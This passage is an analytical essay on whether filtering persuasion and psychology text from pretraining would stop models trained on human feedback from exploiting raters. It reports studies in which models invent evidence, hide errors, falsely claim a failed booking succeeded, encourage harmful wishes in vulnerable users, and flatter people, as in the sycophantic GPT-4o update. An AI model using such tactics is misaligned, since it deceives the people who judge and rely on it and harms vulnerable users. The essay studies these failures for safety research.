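At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This was least realistic for the therapy chats, so the researchers then made only 2% of users in those chats exploitable. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the rest sensible advice. This got higher ratings than encouraging everyone, which would have put off the other 98%. The chatbot told users apart using notes on each user's character, which were included in the conversation. In the main version the notes hinted that an exploitable user was gullible or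 too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the notes didn't mention gullibility. The chatbot apparently needed a cue that went with high ratings, whether or not a psychologist would recognise it.

The researchers simulated these users and wrote in their weaknesses. A language model told to reward encouragement may be much easier to win over than a lonely person with doubts about what they are doing. Williams and colleagues call their set-up for the undecided users unrealistic.

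Raters are harder to target than users because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer. It can't adapt to that person, so it can only exploit weaknesses that most raters share. The exception is when raters hold the conversations themselves, because they reveal things about themselves as they go.

### The flattering GPT-4o

One real case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

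OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separates the causes.

People's approval misled OpenAI again when it was deciding whether to release the update. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. The company's standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

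This is the clearest example of a widely used model gaining approval through flattery. However, OpenAI describes such updates as new rounds of training on top of a pretrained model, so the flattering version and its replacement presumably had much the same knowledge of people. They differed in what the later training had rewarded.

### Two kinds of tactic

Most of these tactics are either *concealment tactics*, which exploit what the rater can't see or doesn't have time to check, or *psychological tactics*, which use emotion, flattery or bias.

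| Tactic | Who observed it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or selectively quoted evidence | Wen and colleagues | Concealment |
| Coherent arguments with subtle errors | Wen and colleagues | Concealment |
| Tangled code that passes simple tests | Wen and colleagues | Concealment |
| Code without the errors people look for first | Wen and colleagues | Concealment |
| Claiming that a failed booking succeeded | Williams and colleagues | Concealment |
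| Leaving out the drawbacks of a harmful choice | Williams and colleagues | Mostly concealment |
| Talking a user out of a booking that failed | Williams and colleagues | Both |
| Encouraging harmful wishes in vulnerable users | Williams and colleagues | Psychological |
| Agreeing with a user's politics | Williams and colleagues | Psychological |
| Flattery, and validation of doubt or anger | OpenAI | Psychological |

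The line between concealment and persuasion isn't sharp. An invented statistic works both because the rater can't check it in time and because people tend to trust exact figures. A defender of the proposal could argue that all concealment depends on psychology, because hiding something from people requires knowing where they won't look. Knowing the limits of people's attention does count as persuasion knowledge, and a model could use it to hide things deliberately.

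The tactics in these experiments don't seem to need knowledge of persuasion or psychology, though. The programs fooled people after training against a script. A chatbot only has to know what a successful booking sounds like to claim that one succeeded. To invent the inspector's testimony in the warehouse case, a model has to know how reports quote witnesses, which it can learn from newspapers. Removing books on cognitive bias and salesmanship would not remove this knowledge.

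Removing this knowledge might weaken the psychological tactics, or at least the more skilled ones. A model trained on little text about dependency or grooming might be worse at recognising a dependent user from a few hints, or at wording encouragement so that it sounds like care. Simpler tactics would probably survive. Agreeing with a user's politics, for example, only requires identifying the user's views, and almost every kind of training text includes people agreeing with each other. Feedback training might also teach such habits from scratch to a model trained on filtered data.

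The most skilled psychological tactics are also least useful against raters, because the model usually doesn't know who the raters are. Flattery and agreement work on raters in general, so removing knowledge of persuasion and psychology might still help somewhat there. But the tactics that fooled paid evaluators in the reading and programming tasks all relied on concealment.

Feedback can even reinforce a bias that exploits no weakness in the rater. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built models whose better answers also carried a bias, such as promoting a brand. Raters chose those answers for their quality, which made the bias more common.

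### Psychological technique against plain facts

Unlike these experiments, a much larger study of political opinion directly compares psychological techniques with other ways of persuading people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, in which 19 language models tried to change participants' minds on 707 issues. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions for each conversation. One was simply to be as persuasive as it could, and another was to offer plenty of facts and evidence. Several drew on research into persuasion, including storytelling, appeals to what other people think, *moral reframing* (tying the argument to the listener's own values) and *deep canvassing* (drawing out the listener's views before arguing).

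The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for the simple instruction. The next-best instruction beat the simple one by 1.37 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than telling the model nothing about how to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explains an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions tested.

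They also tried a method close to feedback training. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open models, this made conversations 2.32 points more persuasive. The chosen replies contained more claims, and a smaller share of those claims were accurate, though the reward model hadn't been explicitly trained to favor factual claims, whether true or false. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, because instructing one model to make things up produced more inaccurate claims but no significant gain in persuasion. The loss of accuracy looks more like a side effect of making more claims.

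A later experiment shows that telling models to use facts isn't reliably the best instruction. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four newer models the same instruction and found no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. On immigration, it raised agreement by 19.6 percentage points, against 21.0 for the plain request. It seemed to help some models slightly, but it clearly made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, reducing its effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Chen and colleagues didn't test moral reframing or deep canvassing in that comparison, so their result isn't evidence for those techniques.

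These results may not carry over to raters, who are trying to find out whether an answer is right rather than forming an opinion on immigration. Every model in these experiments also still had its knowledge of psychology, and may have used it to decide which facts to mention. A model told to use deep canvassing may do it badly, and the technique might work better in a longer conversation.

Even so, if a model's power over people came mostly from persuasion research, telling it to use that research should have helped more than it did. Removing that research from the training data would still leave a model able to produce many plausible claims, which raters would struggle to check. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.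 A rater who needs thirty seconds to check a claim can check six in three minutes.

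## Could feedback training find raters' weaknesses without the knowledge?

Filtering might weaken psychological tactics such as flattery, but the filtered model would still go through feedback training, where the raters' choices would give it a second source of information about people.

### A record of raters' errors

Filtering pretraining documents doesn't change the preference data, which developers collect later. Each comparison in that data records two answers and which one the rater chose, so the data shows raters' weaknesses even if nobody has written them down. If hurried raters tend to choose whichever answer cites a witness, a reward model has to reproduce that pattern to predict their choices well. It then applies the pattern to far more answers than the raters judged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought training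 on human comparisons to modern neural networks. In its experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the systems did, and the reward model scored the rest.

Random errors, such as sometimes clicking the wrong button, do little harm because they shrink the gaps between scores without favouring any kind of answer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Errors that favour one kind of answer are worse, because a reward model can't distinguish them from good judgement.

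There is some evidence that raters' errors do lean one way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed a dataset in which people scored requests to an AI from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The less consistent half of the raters gave lower harm scores than the more consistent half, by about 13 points on average, and leaving out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. That looks like a framing effect, which is on Skladany's list of things to keep out of training data. If enough raters shared it, a reward model could learn the effect from their scores without reading a word about framing. (An inconsistent score isn't necessarily a wrong one, though, and Ghafouri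 and colleagues didn't train a reward model on these data.)

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* measured reward models' bias toward agreeing with users. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, taking more samples made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

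A reward model is usually a pretrained language model too, adapted to output a score. If developers filtered its pretraining data as well, it might be slower to learn a subtle bias in the raters' choices, but it might also be worse at recognising manipulation. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

### What a filter does to the odds

How much a filter helps depends on how hard training pushes towards high scores. The standard set-up looks for the best trade-off between a high average score and staying close to the starting model, meaning the model as it was before feedback training. It maximises

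average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an answer to a given question, r(y) is the reward model's score for it, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and π(y) is the probability after feedback training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers, and measures how far the probabilities have moved. The positive number β sets how heavily training penalizes this change, so a small β means strong pressure to score well.

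*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and exp(x) is e raised to the power x. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out. The formula offers the proposal some hope, because an answer with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its score.

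Now divide the answers into exploiting and honest ones and suppose, for simplicity, that all the exploiting answers get one score and all the honest answers another. Let p₀ be the share of exploiting answers before feedback training, p their share afterwards, and Δ their reward advantage, which is their score minus the honest answers' score. Then

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) · exp(Δ/β)

The final odds of an exploiting answer are its starting odds times exp(reward advantage/β). *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which also divides answers into good and bad, shows that the penalty pulls harder as the log-odds move further from their starting value, which is why odds are the natural unit. Training settles where that pull, multiplied by β, equals the reward advantage.

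Suppose the starting model gives one exploiting answer for every 1,000 honest ones, the reward advantage is 1 and β is 0.1. By the usual preference formula, an advantage of 1 means raters pick the exploiting answer about 73% of the time. Training multiplies the starting odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, so the final odds are about 22 to 1 and about 96% of answers are exploiting. If a filter cuts the starting odds a hundredfold, to 1 to 100,000, the final share is about 18%. That large improvement disappears if the developer halves β to 0.05, because the multiplier becomes exp(20), or about 485 million, and the filtered model's share rises above 99%.

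| Reward advantage Δ | Raters who pick the exploiting answer | β | Final share, unfiltered | Final share, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.1 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.1 | 96% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.1 | over 99% | 97% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.05 | over 99% | over 99% |

With β at 0.1, this filter changes which kind of answer is in the majority only if raters prefer the exploiting one between about 67% and 76% of the time. Below that range, honest answers stay in the majority even without the filter, though the filter makes exploiting answers much rarer. Above it, exploiting answers become the majority even with the filter.

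A developer could also reach 18% without filtering anything, by giving raters enough time or help that they pick the exploiting answer 63% of the time instead of 73%. Modest improvements in judging can help as much as very thorough filtering, because the odds of exploitation after training grow exponentially with the reward advantage but only in proportion to the starting odds.

A defender of the proposal could reasonably reply that a filter would make exploiting answers clumsier as well as rarer. If the filter also lowers their reward advantage over honest answers from 1 to 0.8, they make up about 3% of answers at the end of training. But a model that understands people less may write worse honest answers too. If honest answers lose more reward than exploiting ones and the advantage rises to 1.2, exploiting answers make up about 62% at the end.

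### Waiting for a rare answer

The formula describes where training would end if it could take every possible answer into account. Real training learns from the answers that the model happens to produce. If an exploiting answer has a probability of one in 100,000 and the developer samples 100,000 answers, the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

An answer with a probability of one in ten million has about a 1% chance of appearing at all. An answer that never appears earns no reward, so a strong enough filter could prevent exploitation that the formula predicts.

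Once a rewarded answer appears, training makes it a little more likely to appear again, so a weaker filter would mostly delay exploitation rather than prevent it. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove for a simplified language model that the number of scored answers needed grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the starting probability of the rewarded answer. Making that answer a hundred times less likely therefore requires a hundred times as many samples. If the model does no better on a question than choosing tokens at random, the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer, making a rewarded paragraph practically impossible to find. Their theorem concerns correct answers, but the mathematics only requires that the answer earn the reward.

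The barrier is much lower when the model gets credit for each correct step instead of only for a complete answer. Human approval often works a bit like this. Christiano and colleagues trained systems to play Enduro, a racing game in which random driving rarely passes another car, so the game's score gave little guidance. Raters tended to reward any progress towards passing, and a system trained on their choices did better than one trained on the score.

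Graded approval would help a model towards a manipulative answer in the same way. Suppose the most effective answer combines a confident tone, a made-up citation and a compliment, and the filtered model produces each of these independently in one answer in 100. All three would appear together in one answer in a million, so 100,000 samples would have only about a 10% chance of including such an answer. But each ingredient would appear about 1,000 times, and if each raises the score by itself, training can reinforce them separately. A filter should protect better against tactics that raise the score only when complete, such as winning someone's trust over several turns before abusing it.

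In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested how much exposure in pretraining is enough for later training to build on. They pretrained small models on invented arithmetic problems, nearly all with one kind of setting, and varied how many very simple problems with a second setting they mixed in (the same sums might be about teachers in schools instead of animals in zoos). They then used reinforcement learning on both settings. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to carry their skill over to it. At 1% they succeeded, even on problems ten times as long as those they had seen in that setting during pretraining.

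So a filter can apparently stop later training from building a skill only if it removes almost every example of that skill. The figures probably won't carry over, because these models had 100 million parameters and learned sums with checkable answers. But if a similar threshold applied to persuasion, the filter would have to remove nearly all the training text in which people influence one another.

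### Prevention, delay or no effect

Filtering would prevent a kind of exploitation if the filtered model almost never produced it and no weaker version of it scored well. It could also keep exploitation rare if the reward advantage was small compared with β. If the model still produced such answers occasionally and the advantage was large, filtering would only delay the result. It would have no effect on tactics that never depended on the missing text, because the model would be as likely to start with them as before. The amount of training needed to restore filtered biology knowledge is a poor guide here, because feedback training only has to find answers that score well, not restore the missing knowledge.

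This argument relies on simplifications. The hundredfold cut is invented, and nobody has measured how much removing psychology text would change the odds of a flattering answer. Real answers can also receive many different scores, not just two. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that a few rare answers with extremely high scores can make sycophancy more common even where agreeing answers score worse on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the KL penalty doesn't solve the problem when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are more common than in a bell curve.

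*Catastrophic Goodhart* also notes that developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. That would weaken the filter in the worked example. The unfiltered model reaches 96% exploiting answers with a divergence of about 6.4. If the filtered model is allowed the same divergence, and all of it goes towards exploiting answers, their share ends at about 62% instead of 18%.

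Developers can limit this exploitation by stopping training early or collecting new comparisons as the model changes. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training. New comparisons correct the reward model's mistakes only where the raters don't make the same mistakes.

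### The hand in front of the camera

The best-known example of a shared mistake comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the paper by Christiano and colleagues. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, and people judged its attempts from video. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it.

Systems trained this way begin by acting at random, and this one had read nothing about depth perception or anything else. There is no reason to think it represented a viewer. Presumably some of its early movements happened to look like grasping, people preferred them, and training made them more common. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the error. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth. In the formula's terms, the lines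 reduced the reward advantage of the fake grasp without changing the robot's knowledge.

The robot example is an anecdote, and OpenAI gives no figures for how long the trick took to emerge. A hand also has far fewer positions than a paragraph has wordings, so a random movement is much more likely to fool a camera than random text is to flatter a reader. But a filtered language model wouldn't start from random text. It would have been trained on an enormous number of polite conversations, and politeness is similar to flattery.

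### Steering people from a record of their choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a method closer to feedback training. They first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple game, from records of people playing it. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer the first, and tested the adversary on new people. The predictor substituted for people, much as a reward model does, because training against real people would have been too slow.

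In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face worth a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't favor one by giving it more. Even so, 157 new players chose its target square 70% of the time, where equal rewards would suggest 50%. In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target square early, then assigned the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose it. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the simulated people to choose the target only 58% of the time, so the first adversary had learned something fairly specific to human players.

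In another game, players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols and got no information about how a player was doing, much like a language model that doesn't know who will rate its answer. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect was small, but the adversary produced it by exploiting a weakness that people share.

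In the last game, which tested trust, players could send money to the adversary over ten rounds. The money tripled on the way, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once players were investing, and returned nothing in the final round. It worked out this confidence trick, which pays off only when complete, using just a model of how people respond. When the researchers rewarded equal earnings instead, the same method produced an adversary that narrowed the gap between its earnings and the players'.

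The adversary used no language, so it needed no psychology text. It did need records of human behaviour, so a defender of the proposal could fairly say that the study confirms how much a manipulator needs such data. But feedback training provides that data by design. In the chatbot experiment by Williams and colleagues, ratings were also enough to teach the model which users to treat differently.

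A better objection is that the adversary in these games had only two to five options at each step. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so trial and error gets it much less far. Weaknesses found in a model of people may also carry over only partly to real people. The adversary that steered real players to its target 70% of the time did so 76% of the time against the predictor. The gap can be far larger, as *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports: picture alterations generated by neural networks also change how people classify the pictures, but they affect machines far more.

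### Training a language model to persuade

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to persuade another model in ordinary language. The reward was how far it shifted the other model's position on a debatable claim, measured on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. After training on about 2,700 examples, its average gain over three rounds of conversation rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also became more persuasive to two models from other families that it hadn't trained against, so it had learned more than how to persuade one particular model.

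The reward measured only how far the listener had moved, not why. Across the models that Cheng and You analysed, the most common strategies were appeals to evidence, credibility and impact. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that facts often persuade better than psychological technique.

However, every listener was a language model. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to check whether the listening models' changes of view were reasonable. The persuader had also gone through ordinary pretraining, so it started with whatever knowledge of persuasion it had learned from internet text. The experiment therefore shows that training on results can make a model more persuasive, but not whether such training could replace the knowledge missing from a filtered model.

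The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. If that coefficient is read as β in the odds formula, a reward advantage of about 0.005 would cancel a hundredfold filter. Yet the trained model's gain stayed far below the 1.27 points that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, achieved against the same listener. Something other than the penalty limited the small model, perhaps its ability or the amount of training. A filter might add to that limit, because the model would have to discover good arguments by trial and error. Repeating the experiment with a filtered and an unfiltered model, and counting how many more conversations the filtered one needed to reach 0.38, would show how much the filter slows learning.

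## What text would have to go, and how widely is it spread?

To build the filtered model for such an experiment, a developer would first have to decide which text teaches persuasion. Skladany would ban behavioural economics and neuroscience, but people also write about influence without any science, and practise it without writing about it. Training text can carry persuasion knowledge in at least four ways:

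- *Stated science*: papers and textbooks on how people decide and what sways them.
- *Practical instruction*: manuals and advice on selling, negotiation, seduction or propaganda.
- *Demonstration*: text in which people try to influence each other, such as novels, advertisements, speeches and forum quarrels.
- *Unstated regularities*: patterns that no document describes, such as which kinds of post win approval.

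*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) is useful for estimating the size of each class. It sorts a cleaned sample of web text, 200 billion tokens long, into 24 topics and 24 formats. A large language model labelled about 100,000 pages, and small classifiers trained to imitate it labelled the whole sample. None of the categories is psychology or persuasion, so any figure for the four classes has to combine the categories' shares with guesswork. The sample also leaves out the books that some developers add to web text, which is where many of the manuals would be.

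### Papers and textbooks

Stated science is the easiest class to find, because it has its own vocabulary and journals. In the sample, academic writing makes up 2.7% of the text and knowledge articles, such as encyclopaedia entries, another 3.6%, for a total of 6.3%. Health, business, politics, social life, and science and technology could plausibly include research on influence, and together these topics make up 30.8% of the text. Topic and format are nearly independent in these data, so academic writing and knowledge articles on these topics should make up roughly 30.8% of the 6.3%, or 1.9% of all the text. If one in ten of these documents is about how people think or what influences them (a guess), stated science makes up about 0.2% of web text.

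Developers usually filter web text before training on it. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filter, keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational. Wettig and colleagues found that it raises the share of academic writing and knowledge articles from 6.3% to 24.9% and cuts product pages from 11.5% to 4.1%. After this filtering, the same method of estimation gives about 1% for stated science. This kind of filtering therefore reduces advertising, but it also concentrates textbooks, which is the opposite of what Skladany wants.

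The crudest way to remove explicit statements of the science would be to filter out pages that contain any of a list of technical terms. A list containing *anchoring*, *framing* and *priming* would also remove pages about boats, carpentry and paint. Word lists can also have less predictable side effects. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested a list that developers have used to filter offensive text on samples of the web. The list removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women, but only 2.3% of those that named Western men.

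Subject labels work much better. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) gave each of 23.6 billion web documents a subject code compatible with the Dewey library system, which has a main class for philosophy and psychology. The labelling took 512 chips about a week, which a large laboratory could easily afford. They tested the approach on mathematics in a sample of about 105 million documents. The mathematics code found 98.0% of the pages from hand-picked mathematics sites while selecting only 0.5% of the sample. A simple classifier trained on mathematical text had to select 47.9% of the sample to find as many.

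The 98% figure probably overstates how much psychology text a subject code would catch, because the test pages came from sites devoted almost entirely to mathematics. When Hojel and colleagues labelled FineMath, a dataset other researchers built to teach models mathematics, only 61.9% of its documents got the mathematics code. Physics and economics were common among the rest. A psychology code would presumably also miss much of the relevant text on marketing, law and military history. Filtering by that code would also delete research on psychiatry, teaching and helping people stop smoking, unless someone made exceptions.

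### Manuals and advice

The amount of practical instruction is harder to estimate. Tutorials and list-style articles ("ten ways to close a sale") make up 6.7% of the sample, and text about business, politics and social life makes up 20.2%. About 1.4% of the text should fall into both groups. If a quarter of that is advice on getting other people to do things, such advice makes up about 0.3% of web text. Blogs also contain it, so the true figure could easily be double.

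A filter could look for how-to guides on these topics, but it would then have to separate a seduction manual from advice on job interviews, parenting or calming an angry customer. The difference lies in the writer's purpose, which classifiers judge poorly. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, trained a classifier to distinguish web pages that promote a harm from pages that discuss it. For sexual content, 92% of its flags were correct and it caught 88% of the harmful pages. For "ideological harm", which covers disinformation and political radicalisation, the figures were 64% and 57%. Most of the false alarms were news reports that described something harmful without endorsing it. The researchers had removed some of the safe pages from their data, so a larger share of the classifier's flags would be wrong on the raw web.

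Persuasion manuals are probably closer to propaganda than to pornography in how easily a classifier can spot them. A more basic problem with borrowing this kind of filter is that Mendu and colleagues deliberately keep pages that only discuss a harm. That is sensible if the aim is to stop a model imitating hateful text. But a leaflet that warns pensioners about telephone fraud has to explain how the caller creates a sense of urgency, and a model could learn the trick from the leaflet as well as from a fraudster's handbook, so removing the knowledge would mean removing the leaflet too.

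### Novels, advertisements and quarrels

Text that demonstrates persuasion is a far larger class. Product pages make up 11.5% of the sample and comment sections 8.3%. The total rises to about 33% with organisations' announcements (3.4%), transcripts of speeches and interviews (2.5%), spam and short advertisements (2.2%), fiction, poems and lyrics (1.9%), user reviews (1.9%) and organisations' descriptions of themselves (1.7%). Including personal blogs (22.9%) and essays and other professional nonfiction (6.6%) would raise it to about 63%. These totals count all the text in formats where people often try to influence each other. Much of that text doesn't try to influence anyone, and nobody seems to have measured how much does.

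Linguists who sort text by *register*, the kind of text and the situation it suits, have a category that covers some of this material. It is called "informational persuasion" and consists of text that informs in order to sell or convince. Its share ranges from 2.75% to 24.15% across the four collections of web pages compared in *Beyond the English Web* (2021). Some of that spread may come from differences in how people built and labelled the collections, but it is still a reason not to trust any single figure, including the 33%.

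People also disagree about how to classify a document. Hojel and colleagues asked six people to label documents by subject, format, depth of reasoning and educational level. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of people ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. Agreement between two language models given the same task was 0.81. A developer could therefore filter fairly consistently using a model's labels, but Skladany wants outside inspectors to check samples of training data, and they would often disagree with the model and with one another.

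A developer can use format labels to find product pages, but not to find the chapter in which a character talks a friend out of her savings, so the developer has to keep all the fiction or delete all of it. Some of this text would be easier to give up than the rest. *Register Always Matters* (2025) trained a separate model on each register and compared the models' accuracy on standard tests. Informational persuasion produced one of the weaker models, while opinion produced the fourth best. That suggests dropping sales copy could reduce accuracy less than dropping argument, although training on one register alone is very different from leaving it out.

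### What wins approval

Some regularities are not stated in any document, so there is no document to remove. Suppose forum posts that open by admitting a mistake tend to get kinder replies. A model that reads a million threads could learn this pattern from the individual examples, even if nobody ever described it. The coin experiment by Treutlein and colleagues showed that models can do this, though unreliably, and the web contains far more threads than that experiment had coin flips.

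Stripping out vote counts and "likes" wouldn't be enough, because people's approval also affects which pages enter the training data. As Stranisci and Hardmeier describe, the OpenWebText collection consists of pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. The developers of GPT-3 used OpenWebText, along with Wikipedia and books, as examples of good text when training a classifier to discard bad text.

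A newer filter, DCLM, keeps the 10% of web pages that most resemble a reference set. According to Wettig and colleagues, that set consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4, which had already been trained on human feedback. Raters' tastes can therefore influence a model's pretraining data before any rater has seen the model's answers. To remove this influence, a developer would have to choose pages without regard to whether anyone liked them, which would let in a lot of spam.

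### Learning from scraps

Even when a document states the knowledge explicitly, a filter can miss it because the document is mainly about something else. A well-known case is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose paper had Alec Radford as first author. Rathi and Radford recount that OpenAI trained it on English documents, a few of which contained short passages of French. In one, a man says that he isn't the cleverest in the world, then adds in French that he is no imbecile. The model still learned enough French to show some basic ability when given the right prompt.

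The case involved only basic French, so it doesn't show that scraps can replace a whole literature. It does show that sorting by document can leave French in the data, since every one of those pages was correctly labelled as English. A sentence that plays on someone's guilt would be harder to spot than French, because it looks like any other sentence.

Influence functions estimate how much a model's output would change if a given piece of training text had counted for more or less. Grosse and colleagues (2023) made these estimates for individual tokens instead of whole documents. According to Rathi and Radford's summary of the result, tokens in the same document can differ greatly in their influence on what a model writes. A single paragraph on flattery in a long history of the French court might therefore have more influence than the rest of the book, even though the whole document would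 be labelled as history.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) used influence functions to look for the documents that matter for factual knowledge and for mathematical reasoning. It concluded that reasoning draws on procedural knowledge, or knowledge of how to do something. If persuasion is more like reasoning than like recalling a fact, a model would learn it mainly from text that shows how it is done, such as manuals and especially demonstrations. Deleting research on persuasion would then remove the model's ability to explain anchoring but leave most of what it needs to use it. Nobody appears to have traced a model's flattery or persuasion back to its training text in this way, and it would be useful to do so before anyone builds a filter.

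One response is to remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford found that this does less collateral damage in medicine, where a classifier can pick out the name of a drug from the sentence around it. It is less clear which words a classifier would pick out of a quarrel. In one version of their method, the model still reads the unwanted tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Because the model may still learn something about those tokens from the surrounding text, they also tried replacing them with a blank marker, which leaves gaps in what the model reads.

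### Sixty-seven million documents

Filters also make mistakes, and these add up quickly when the target is rare. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, 2% of them about persuasion, and a filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The 2% is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since stated science and practical instruction together make up about 0.5% of web text on the estimates above, and about 1.4% after FineWeb-Edu's filtering.

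The filter catches 18 million of the 20 million targets. It also flags 5% of the other 980 million documents, which is 49 million. So it removes 67 million documents, 73% of them innocent, and 2 million targets remain. More generally, if s is the share of documents that are targets, c the share of targets caught and f the share of other documents wrongly flagged, then

innocent share of what is removed = (1 − s)·f / ((1 − s)·f + s·c)

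If the developer could cut wrong flags from 5% to 1% without missing any more targets, the share of flagged text that was flagged wrongly would fall to 35%. Usually, though, reducing wrong flags means missing more targets. When Hojel and colleagues loosened their simple classifier for mathematics to find 98.5% of the vetted pages instead of 74.6%, the text it selected rose from 3.8% of the sample to 47.9%.

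The 49 million innocent documents lost, out of 980 million, would mostly be the ones that look most like the filter's target, such as advice on grief, teaching and difficult conversations. Losing that many would be bearable if the filter chose them at random.

It is harder to say whether the 2 million remaining targets matter. They would make up about 0.2% of the filtered data. In the arithmetic experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 0.1% was too little for later training to build on and 1% was enough. The odds formula for feedback training gives a rough estimate of the effect if we make the crude assumption that the starting odds of an exploiting answer fall in proportion to the text that teaches it. Removing 90% of that text would then cut the odds tenfold, which in the earlier worked example would leave exploiting answers at 69% of the total instead of 96%. The hundredfold cut assumed in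 that example would require a filter that catches 99% of the text.

All of this assumes that only the 2% teaches the tactic. The table shows the same filter applied to wider and narrower targets, treating shares of text as shares of documents.

| What the filter targets | Share of documents (estimate or assumption) | Documents removed | Innocent share of those removed | Targets as a share of what remains |
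|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated science and instruction, raw web | 0.5% | 54 million | 92% | 0.05% |
| The worked example | 2% | 67 million | 73% | 0.2% |
| Demonstration, without blogs and essays | 33% | 331 million | 10% | 5% |
| All social text | 74% | 679 million | 2% | 23% |

The share of non-target documents falls because the wider targets include novels and forum threads, so the drop is not evidence of a better filter.

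### A narrow filter or a wide one

A large laboratory could now build a narrow filter that removes only text stating the science or giving practical instruction. A model trained on the remaining data would have few names for techniques, little knowledge of the experiments behind them and fewer step-by-step methods. It would do badly if asked to plan a campaign around loss aversion, and might well pass Skladany's jailbreak test. It should also be worse at working out tactics that few people use in ordinary life. These limits could make the filter worthwhile against deliberate misuse.

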